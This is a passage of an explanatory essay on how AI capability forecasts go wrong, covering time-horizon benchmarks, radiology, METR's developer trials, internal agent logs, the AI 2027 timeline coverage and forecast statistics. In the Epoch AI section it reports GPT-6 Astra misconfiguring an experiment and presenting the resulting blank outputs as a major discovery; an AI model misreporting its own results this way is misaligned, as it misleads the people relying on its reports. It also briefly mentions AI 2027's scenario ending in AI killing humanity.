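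These results do not give the error rate on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. They also do not show that people are more consistent than models, because nobody asked the four people tested for 16 correct answers in a row. Each person tried one question from every family, and 90.8% of their answers were right, which is lower than the single-try scores of the five best models.

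Visual perception errors also made up 73% of the wrong answers. Letting Gemini 4 Carbon reason longer raised its consistent accuracy from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. A forecaster therefore cannot apply one reliability figure to every kind of job.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton said at a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it completely obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, but then added that it might take ten. His career advice follows from this forecast about ability only if better image-reading soon leads to fewer jobs.

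The forecast about ability was partly right. In 2017 a Stanford team tested a program called CheXNet against four radiologists on 420 chest X-rays. On a measure that penalizes both missed cases of pneumonia and false alarms, the program scored 0.435, higher than the radiologists' average of 0.387. In 2020 a Google team reported in *Nature* that its system missed fewer breast cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the doctors who had originally read the scans.

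John Zech and colleagues showed in 2018 that programs trained to find pneumonia on X-rays from some hospitals often did worse on X-rays from others. Most early systems also looked for only one condition or a few, while a radiologist checking for pneumonia is expected to notice a tumour too.

Image-reading software has nevertheless become useful. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI sorted mammograms by risk, so most needed one radiologist instead of the usual two. This reduced readings by 44%. Full results, published in 2026, showed that radiologists working with AI caught more cancers and no more cancers than usual appeared between screenings.

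The number of American radiologists rose despite Hinton's advice, and so did training places and pay. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Hospitals were still training radiologists in late 2026, by which time even Hinton's ten years had passed.

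Part of the explanation is that radiologists do more than read images. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images. They spent the rest on things like talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If software took over all the reading and the number of scans stayed the same, a hospital would need 36% fewer hours from radiologists. A 56% increase in scans would return the hours to their original level (1 / 0.64 = 1.56), and cheaper, faster reading makes such an increase more likely.

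Hinton's main mistake was therefore to assume that useful software would replace workers, although he also underestimated how long it would take to make the software reliable. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. That is a fair reading of his forecast, but not of his advice. A medical student who followed the advice would have avoided a well-paid profession that was short of staff.

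### The developers who expected to be faster

A tool can also solve many tasks without being useful to the people who do them. One example is the METR experiment in which programmers misjudged their own speed, a randomised trial in early 2025. The 16 experienced programmers worked on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

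The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of almost 40%.

Checking is one way that a capable tool can cost time. Suppose a task takes a programmer T hours, an AI solves it with probability p, and checking the result takes c hours. If the AI fails, the programmer does the whole task by hand. The expected time with AI is then:

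c + (1 − p) · T

If a programmer checks the AI's work and does the task by hand when the AI fails, the AI saves time on average only if c, the time spent checking, is less than p · T, where p is the AI's chance of success and T is the time the task takes by hand. For a two-hour task with a 50% chance of success, the limit is one hour. If checking takes half an hour, the programmer needs 1.5 hours on average. If it takes an hour and a quarter, the average is 2.25 hours, which is longer than doing the task without AI. People who know a project very well can do its tasks quickly, so T is small for them, and they may have high standards that make c large.

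The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools have changed so much. METR began a larger one in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. With AI, programmers from the original group now took an estimated 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited programmers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand, and AI presumably helped most with those tasks.

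People who still cite the 19% slowdown as evidence about current tools make the same mistake as forecasters who assume that AI won't soon be able to do what it can't do yet. The finding about self-assessment should remain valid for longer, since even after finishing the work, the programmers thought the tools had sped them up.

### Tests compared with the companies' own work

The best evidence for 2026 comes from AI companies' records of how their own staff use agents. In November, Naam compared these records with time horizons he estimated from scores on Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, which he took from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

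Those ratios compare the same models. Naam also took the best benchmark figure for 1 September, 26.7 hours, and got ratios of 133 and 177. The internal horizons must then be very short:

OpenAI: 26.7 hours / 133 = 12 minutes

Google: 26.7 hours / 177 = 9 minutes

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and to sort the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. The company left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), extended the analysis with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, shown in the first two rows below. The last two rows come from drawing METR's type of curve through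 those percentages, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figure for October is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio. Two points are too few to say much about tasks that take a quarter of an hour, so the bottom row is very rough. But the table shows how much the choice of success rate matters. Over seven months, the horizon grew 2.6-fold at 50%, doubling every five months, while there was almost no progress at 80%. Agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve.

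The gap is also smaller at 50%. If the best models have a benchmark horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week, that is roughly 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. The gap is still very large, and Naam seems right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents do unaided at work.

Several objections concern the size of the gap. Critics told Naam, for example, that some real tasks are impossible. METR's tasks all have a solution, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug in a system it can't access, or to make a bad idea work. The invented system used earlier to explain METR's curve has an 80% horizon of 52 minutes. If 15% of its tasks were impossible, it would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon would fall to 10 minutes. If 19% were impossible, the horizon would be under two minutes, about 1/32 of its original length, and at 20% there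 would be no 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could therefore explain most of the gap at 80%, but not the gap at 50%, because even with 19% of tasks impossible, the 50% horizon would fall by less than half.

Another objection is that the index combines many subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's overall index, but 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Converting the overall score into a software horizon therefore overstates the model's ability somewhat. But the two-point gap between its overall and software scores is only half the overall difference between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, much too little to account for a factor of 33. Naam also has no comparable figures from Anthropic, whose agents may do better.

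Human help matters more than either of these. METR's tasks come with complete written instructions, while a researcher at OpenAI can start with a vague request and correct the agent along the way. In the September report, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention, so agents with human help must have succeeded more than twice as often as agents alone. The rate with help is relevant to forecasting how useful agents will be, and the rate without it to forecasting whether they will replace people.

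OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. When asked hypothetically what they would give up to keep them, the median researcher chose 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Yet the agents fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks if nobody helps. Success also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

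The November figures describe tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and OpenAI cautioned that those choices may have changed since March. Udinmwen (2026) omits this condition in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, which credits agents with completing "46% of multi-hour research jobs" in its summary. If researchers don't delegate tasks they expect agents to fail at, agents would complete a smaller share of all research jobs. If researchers have been delegating harder tasks since March, the agents have improved more than the figures show.

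What the gap means for a forecast depends mainly on whether it is growing. In a comment on Ho (2025), in *Where’s my ten minute AGI?*, Thomas Kwa predicted that more economically realistic tasks would be harder by a constant factor but would improve at a similar rate. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's recent pace of one every 3.6 months it would delay a forecast by a year and a half:

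log2(33) × 3.6 months = 5.0 × 3.6 ≈ 18 months

Naam argues that the gap is widening every month, which would mean the delay keeps growing. The 50% figures in the table weakly support him, with a doubling time of five months against 3.6 months. But they cover only seven months, and a change in what researchers delegate could easily produce a difference of that size.

### Epoch AI tests its own jobs

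Companies' logs cover only work that someone has already decided to delegate. Epoch AI avoided this limitation by choosing tasks from its own staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average in the October round. The researchers considered all of those tasks failures, because a manager would have rejected or revised the work. The models may also have met the easier requirements first, so the 65% figure does not necessarily mean they were 65% of the way to automation.

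An agent that mistakes its own error for a discovery has no reason to try again. In a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for them to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these blanks as a major finding about the models' abilities, whereas a person who knew the subject would have suspected the setup.

By November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) had results for two newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better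 work by people. METR's researchers had found similar weaknesses in tasks that require judgment.

No model met the standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the remaining ones will always look far from automation. The number of tasks removed each year would also be a useful indicator.

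These are also the jobs of one small research organisation. Other tests cover a wider range of work, but *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) looked at three of them and concluded that their tasks were too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply the automation of whole professions. The August 2026 study *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found that agents still struggled with less structured work. It called its findings tentative and acknowledged that its researchers were already known for taking a side in the debate.

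### Reading slow adoption as lack of ability

The opposite error is to conclude that AI cannot do a job because few employers use it for that job. For example, people sometimes cite the growing number of radiologists as proof that software reads scans badly. The Swedish trial is much better evidence on that question, and its results were good.

Employers can have many reasons to delay using AI that is able to do the work. They may need a regulator's approval, not know who would be liable for a mistake, or have to reorganise other work first. Electric motors were on sale in the 1880s and could drive machines by 1900, but they did not supply half of the mechanical power in American factories until about 1920, because owners got the full benefit only after redesigning their buildings.

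Ho gives the everyday example of email. In 2025 the best models could do many software tasks that take people an hour, yet people still wrote their own emails, most of which take far less time. One reason he gives is that a model lacks information such as what two colleagues agreed in a conversation last week, or which opportunities its user would want to pursue. Giving it access to a calendar is easy, but giving it everything its user has heard would require recording conversations, which raises privacy problems. The model may already write well enough and still be of little use for emails that depend on this information.

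Surveys of people who don't use AI are hard to interpret for the same reason. Ho cites one in which 27% of respondents had never intentionally used it at work. Of these, 58% said AI tools were "not helpful, required or used for their work". That answer could come from someone who tried a chatbot and found it useless, or someone whose employer has never bought one.

Adoption can also change quickly, even where it has been slow. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at list prices, and by October $2,400. Some of the increase came from switching to more expensive models, and the agents had also improved. But anyone who predicted in January that agents would stay marginal, because most OpenAI researchers used them so little, would have been wrong within months.

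Sudden jumps in usage are likely wherever work has to meet a fixed standard before anyone will accept it. A model that produces an acceptable chart 30% of the time and one that does so 60% of the time may both go unused, because checking and redoing the charts takes too long. Usage then stays near zero while the success rate doubles, and it rises sharply once the model is good enough, as happened with Epoch AI's charts. A forecaster who tracked only usage would have seen no progress until AI had taken over the task.

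## Turning uncertainty into a date

A careful forecaster gives a probability for every year in which a milestone might arrive. Headlines have room for only one year, and different ways of choosing it can give dates years apart.

### The most likely year and the median

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 8% in 2031, with a smaller chance for each later year. The mode, or single most likely year, is 2027. The median is the date by which the total reaches 50%:

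By the end of 2029: 20 + 15 + 12 = 47%

By the end of 2030: 47 + 10 = 57%

The median therefore falls in 2030, around April. From the same forecast, one journalist could report that the forecaster expects the milestone in 2027, and another could report 2030. Readers given only one of these years would not learn that the forecaster sees an 80% chance that 2027 is wrong, or a 35% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of 2031.

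The mode comes before the median because the forecast is lopsided, as most AI forecasts are. The milestone cannot arrive in the past, but it could take decades.

Both dates also move as time passes without the milestone. If 2027 ends without it and the forecaster learns nothing else, the forecaster drops the 20% for that year and divides each remaining probability by 0.8. The most likely year becomes 2028, and the median moves from April 2030 to May 2031. A newspaper could report a 13-month delay even though the forecaster's reasoning had not changed.

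### The "delay" of January 2026

In January 2026 several newspapers reported a delay to the forecast in *AI 2027*. The release of a successor model at the end of December had prompted the reports. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian story, reported that Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It said that the forecast for fully autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and that superintelligence was now due in 2034. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* also gave 2034 and described "about a three-year delay".

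AI systems kill humanity in only one of the two endings of Kokotajlo's scenario, and that happens in 2030. Inc's story, which a blog reposted as *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), opened with the false claim that he had predicted the end of the world for April 2027.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in response on 27 January, objected that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared an old mode with a new date of a different kind. The old date, 2027, had been the forecasters' most likely year, while the new dates came from running the model with every parameter at its median value, which gives something closer to a median date. The articles had also presented the results as Kokotajlo's view, although the website displayed Lifland's parameters by default and Lifland expected later dates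 than Kokotajlo did.

The fair comparison is between medians for the same milestone. The authors' record gives these for AGI, by which they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years later |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years later |

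(A year given without a month means the middle of that year.) The delay was therefore real, and the Independent's figure of three years falls between the two changes. But the newspaper also reported that superintelligence had moved from late 2027 to 2034, which is much more than three years. The passage of nine months would also have moved the medians, though probably by less than a year.

The *AI 2027* team deserves some of the blame. They named the project after their most likely year, and they admitted that they had not reported their old medians or new mode very prominently. Scott Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, did give Kokotajlo's median as 2028. Alexander explained that the team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning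 that events had about a 20% chance of moving at least that quickly. In the invented forecast above, 2027 is both the mode and an 80th percentile fast scenario. But the foreword to *AI 2027* had no note explaining the difference between mode and median until November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

### Back to 2027

After January the authors' dates moved earlier again. These are their medians for the Automated Coder, the AI that a leading company would value above its human software engineers:

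| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Ten months after the stories about a delay, their post of 10 November again had 2027 in its title. All of them now thought a harder milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, was likely to arrive in 2027. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

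The forecasts are not fully comparable because the authors had never settled whether to allow for governments or companies slowing AI down. In August, AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would assume AI is developed as fast as is technically feasible. This assumption can only make a date earlier or leave it unchanged. Some authors had already made it, so its effect on the medians is unclear.

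The April revision shows how one result can enter a forecast twice. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, included new METR results, among them Claude Opus 4.6's. Partly because of the new models, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a plain exponential with a four-month doubling time, the lower threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months:

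log2(3) × 4 months = 1.58 × 4 ≈ 6.3 months

Both changes may be right, but they are not two separate pieces of evidence. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very imprecise.

### Good updating and overreaction

Frequent revision is not an error in itself, since a forecaster who never revises is ignoring evidence. The November revision came five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic, which it describes as its single biggest source. By the revision's calculation, if METR was right, AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the forecast model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

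How far such a surprise should move a forecast depends on how much the forecaster trusts the report. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to a fast future, in which AI takes over AI research by the end of 2027. A report of a large speedup has a 40% chance of appearing in that future and a 4% chance otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the chance of the fast future rises to:

(0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.04) = 71%

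Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the report's method is misleading, and that a misleading method would show a large speedup 30% of the time in either future. The chance that the report appears is then 37% in the fast future and about 12% otherwise, and the same calculation gives a 44% probability of the fast future. The forecaster should still raise their estimate a lot, but doubt about this one source is enough to make "likely in 2027" unjustified.

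Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that people were updating too quickly, though he had largely endorsed METR's findings at first. One of his objections is that METR studied the automation of AI research, while many people who expect slow progress doubt the next step, from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts in every field. METR's report contains no evidence about that step, so it should not change their minds about it.

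Tadepalli also tested the large speedups that Anthropic's staff reported, having used a sevenfold speedup in his earlier calculation. By Greenblatt's formula for research progress, researchers who worked seven times as fast because of AI would rather lose 91% of their computing power for experiments than give up the AI. OpenAI's median researcher would have given up only 30%, which implies a speedup of about 1.3. But OpenAI had asked what researchers would give up to avoid going back to GPT-5.2, so the 1.3 excludes whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. The speedup from all AI is probably higher, though a sevenfold speedup still looks doubtful.

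Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought many of the revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. Someone who ignored those descriptions and then revised their forecast sharply when METR confirmed them may have reached the right forecast later than they should have.

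In 2021 the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin worked out how much a rational forecaster's probabilities should move in total. By the time a question is settled, the squares of all the changes in probability should add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. From 20%, that is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A forecaster who goes from 20% to 40% and back, twice, has already reached 0.16 (4 × 0.2²) and is exactly as uncertain as at the beginning. The sum for one question can exceed the average by chance, but a forecaster who exceeds it on many questions is overreacting, and one who stays far below it is reacting too little.

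This test requires the probability of one milestone by one date, under one set of conditions, at every revision. A list of medians is not enough, especially if the milestone changes between revisions, but it does give a rough hint. Repeated moves in one direction suggest that a forecaster is reacting too slowly, and frequent reversals suggest overreaction. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved only later between February 2025 and January 2026, and his dates then moved earlier at each revision in 2026. Because his recent record has one long run in each direction, it could be read as either slow reaction or overreaction.

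The November forecast moved in the right direction, but the forecasters needed more time to establish how far it should move. They wrote that they had wanted to publish quickly, and they could not yet explain with confidence why their model had been wrong. One of their methods kept only the model's runs that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, which gave a median of February 2027. Even the fastest version of the model had given that speedup less than a 4% chance, so this method relies on a small and unusual set of runs. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

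### Ten steps at ninety percent

A detailed scenario adds another source of error, because it describes many events that must all happen. If a story needs ten independent steps and each has a 90% chance, the chance of the whole story is:

0.9^10 = 35%

A story can be unlikely as a whole even when every step in it is likely, but people tend to find a story more believable when it has more steps. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment with 115 participants at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations. The combined event cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, but the average estimate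 (geometric mean) was 0.47% for the combined event and 0.14% for the suspension. The invasion gave people a reason to imagine the suspension, so the longer story felt more likely.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that he and his co-authors tried to write what they thought most likely on the most important points, but had to fill in details that they knew were individually unlikely, such as the exact goals an AI would develop. A reader should therefore not give the story's ending the same probability as its main premise.

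Scenario writers can also get dates wrong by choosing the most likely next step each time. Suppose a project has three independent stages, each with a 50% chance of taking 6 months, a 30% chance of taking 12 and a 20% chance of taking 24. A writer who picks the most likely length for every stage gets 18 months. The project has only a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of finishing that fast, and its median length is 36 months, because a stage can take longer than 6 months but never less. *AI 2027* was written one period at a time, though this may not have affected its overall date, which was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began.

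Multiplying the probabilities of several stages can also make a forecast much too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. At 50% for each stage, his chance would be about 2%. Trump won. Events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, but these stages were linked, since a candidate who has survived the early contests is stronger than one who has yet to face them. Yudkowsky later used the forecast as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy.

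The right number for each step is its probability *given that the earlier steps have happened*. If the first of ten steps has a 90% chance, and each later one has a 98% chance once the previous steps have happened, the total is much higher:

0.9 × 0.98^9 = 75%

Understating the probability of each step has a compounding effect when the probabilities are multiplied. If a forecaster believes each of ten steps has a 97% chance but writes 90% to avoid sounding overconfident, the combined probability falls from 74% to 35%. A list of steps also covers only one route to the milestone. AI could automate its own research without following those steps, so the milestone's probability is the sum over all the routes to it. A forecaster can catch both errors by also estimating the milestone's probability directly and explaining any large difference from the product.

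### Agreement that comes from the same evidence

Before becoming more confident in a date because several forecasters give similar ones, readers should ask whether the forecasters used the same evidence or copied from one another.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) relied heavily on METR's time horizons, which had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. Kokotajlo talked to Greenblatt, broadly agreed with his analysis and moved his own median to the end of 2029. When Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 how fast AI's speedup of coding was growing, surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, but he chose five, partly in deference to Greenblatt and Lifland. Taking other experts' views into account probably makes each forecast better, but it also makes three similar forecasts from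 these people much weaker evidence than three from people who had never read each other's work.

People may also choose a chart because it supports the date they already expect. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* argues that METR's chart became popular because most other ways of extending past trends did not support early dates. If so, the chart's popularity is weak evidence for early dates.

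Statisticians can calculate what such dependence costs. If n forecasts are equally good and any two have errors with correlation r, averaging them is worth as much as averaging this many independent forecasts:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten forecasts whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6 are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6 independent ones. Even a thousand would be worth less than 1.7. If each forecaster is typically wrong by three years, averaging ten independent forecasts would reduce the error to about one year, but averaging these ten would reduce it only to 2.4 years.

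In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, Davidson and several others shortened their timelines after the same METR report. Their agreement is some evidence that the report deserves to be taken seriously, because they know the field well and could have dismissed it. But if METR overestimated Anthropic's acceleration, their new timelines are all likely to be wrong in the same direction. Forecasters can help readers by also publishing the date they would give without their most influential source.

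### Reporting a forecast in full

Brendan Halstead's forecast of August 2026 shows what a full report can include. Lifland and colleagues published his 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the Automated Coder, and he added probabilities for two other dates. Their model had given a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. A newspaper could report his forecast like this:

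*In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance that an Automated Coder would exist by January 2029. This is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by January 2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after January 2050. The chance was 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All of these figures assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.*

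The 60% chance of having an Automated Coder by January 2030 assumes that governments and companies don't slow development enough to delay it beyond that date. If a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that they will, the overall chance falls to 45% (0.75 × 0.60).

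## What the errors do to public expectations and decisions

Few people see a forecast in as much detail as Halstead gave. Most see a headline, a chart on social media or a colleague's summary, which usually leaves out the success rate, the definition of the milestone and every probability except one. The damage depends on whether this short version changes people's expectations, and whether those changed expectations affect their decisions. Neither is certain, even when a forecast reaches millions of people. There is good evidence that AI forecasts reach people, much less that they change expectations, and hardly any that separates their effect on decisions from other influences.

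### How METR's chart lost its caveats

METR was open about the limits of its chart from the start. Its researchers rated the original tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work that tests usually leave out. The critic in Transformer notes that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and thinks METR should have made that its main result. METR found a similar trend in both halves, which seems a fair reason to lead with the trend. But anyone who saw the 30% figure next to the chart would have been slower to apply the trend to ordinary jobs.

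Most people saw only the chart. As Marcus points out in *The latest AI scaling graph*, the paper did not claim that its findings held for tasks in general, but social media posts about it did. None of the posts he looked at mentioned that a result about software might not hold for other kinds of tasks.

In April 2026 the New York Times published an article about METR, which The Star reprinted as *How do you measure an AI boom?*. The reporter explained that METR's chart does not measure job losses and that its tasks cover only programming and AI research. But he also wrote that the length of task an agent could complete "reliably" had been doubling every seven months. The chart's main line shows the length of task that agents complete half the time, a success rate that would not be considered reliable in an employee.

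MIT Technology Review called METR's original plot "the most misunderstood graph in AI" in February and returned to the subject in November. Newsroom America repeated the magazine's warning that people often misinterpret the plot, but left out the 50% success rate and gave the doubling time as four months, where METR's headline figure had been seven.

The evidence is weaker for effects on corporate strategy and share prices. The Times reporter wrote that chief executives had made "radical shifts in strategy" because AI might one day replace whole departments, but he named no executives. He also thought it might be only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart was "holding up the global stock market". An economist could test this by checking whether AI companies' shares move more than usual on days when METR publishes a new time horizon. Until someone does, profits and chip orders explain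 share prices at least as well.

Nguyen and Fithian's example of Senator Bernie Sanders shows that the chart reached at least one lawmaker. Sanders had criticized large technology companies for years, so he might have supported slowing AI development even without the chart.

### The vice president reads *AI 2027*

The post *The “Length” of “Horizons”* says that millions of people have read, watched or heard *AI 2027*, including the US vice president. It gives no source for either claim, but the one about the vice president is correct.

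On 15 May 2025 the New York Times released a podcast in which its columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo. *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), a transcript, gives the newspaper's headline, "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", and the line below it, "Losing your job may be the best-case scenario". The headline used the forecasters' most likely year and omitted Kokotajlo's median, which was 2028.

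Six days later the Times released Douthat's interview with Vice President JD Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Near the end, after Douthat described his previous guest as prophesying imminent doom from AI, Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," though he had not listened to the podcast. Given Douthat's description, the paper was almost certainly *AI 2027*.

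Reading the forecast did not persuade Vance. He said he was worried about chatbots that keep teenagers from forming real relationships, and about a collapse of cybersecurity, but he expected jobs to change relatively slowly. He gave the example of bank tellers, whom people had expected cash machines to replace, and claimed that there were now more tellers than when the machines arrived. Teller numbers did rise for decades, but they have fallen since about 2010, so the example is better evidence that job losses can be long delayed than that jobs are permanently safe. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

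Vance might have worried less without *AI 2027*, but nothing in the interview shows this, and his later remarks don't settle it either. In September 2026 he spoke of "spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI, and Axios, in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), contrasted his tone with the administration's support for deregulation and new data centres. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) judged it unclear how his views might turn into policy. No known policy of his can be traced to *AI 2027*, though he is its best-documented reader, had real power and took the subject seriously.

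### What the public expects

The most useful recent survey is Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which compared American adults with the company's staff. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff answered mostly identical questions in August 2026. The third and fifth rows below also come from this summary.

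| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% (of workers) | Over half |
| Average share of their own working hours they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (of those who use AI at work) | 59% |
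| US economic growth in 2030 implied by their answers (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The researchers calculated the growth rates in the last row by putting each respondent's answers into an economic model. Even the answers from the public imply growth about twice as fast as Americans are used to, and many of those respondents would probably reject that figure if asked about it directly.

The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, so their disagreement is mainly about the next few years. A survey taken once cannot show whether they disagree because the staff have absorbed their leaders' forecasts and the public hasn't. There are other possible explanations, since people who expect fast progress are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and the staff use the newest models all day and have a financial interest in the company's success.

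Sacher and colleagues found that, in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in each group. If a forecast did persuade someone that AI would take their job, it would probably also make them more pessimistic about other people's jobs.

Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans for an earlier study, which the Chinese outlet 新智元 covered in *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026). Of 20 possible harms listed, AI taking jobs was the most common worry, chosen by 64% of respondents. Fewer feared AI acting on its own, the central danger in *AI 2027*, than feared criminals or governments misusing it. 71% wanted regulation. Comparing the two surveys suggests that many people worry about jobs without expecting AI to do most of their own work by 2030. A poll showing high concern is therefore poor evidence that the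 public has accepted short timelines.

### Experiments with forecast dates

In an experiment on whether forecasts change minds, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave about 2,400 American adults short texts in which experts predicted that AI would transform work by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060. Others read no date. People given earlier dates were slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to AI, but they hardly changed their views on when job losses would come or their support for policies such as retraining and a basic income.

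With roughly 600 people in each group, a difference of less than about six percentage points on a yes-or-no question is hard to distinguish from chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but it could have missed a small one. It also tested only one short text, whereas people who follow AI news see such forecasts every week.

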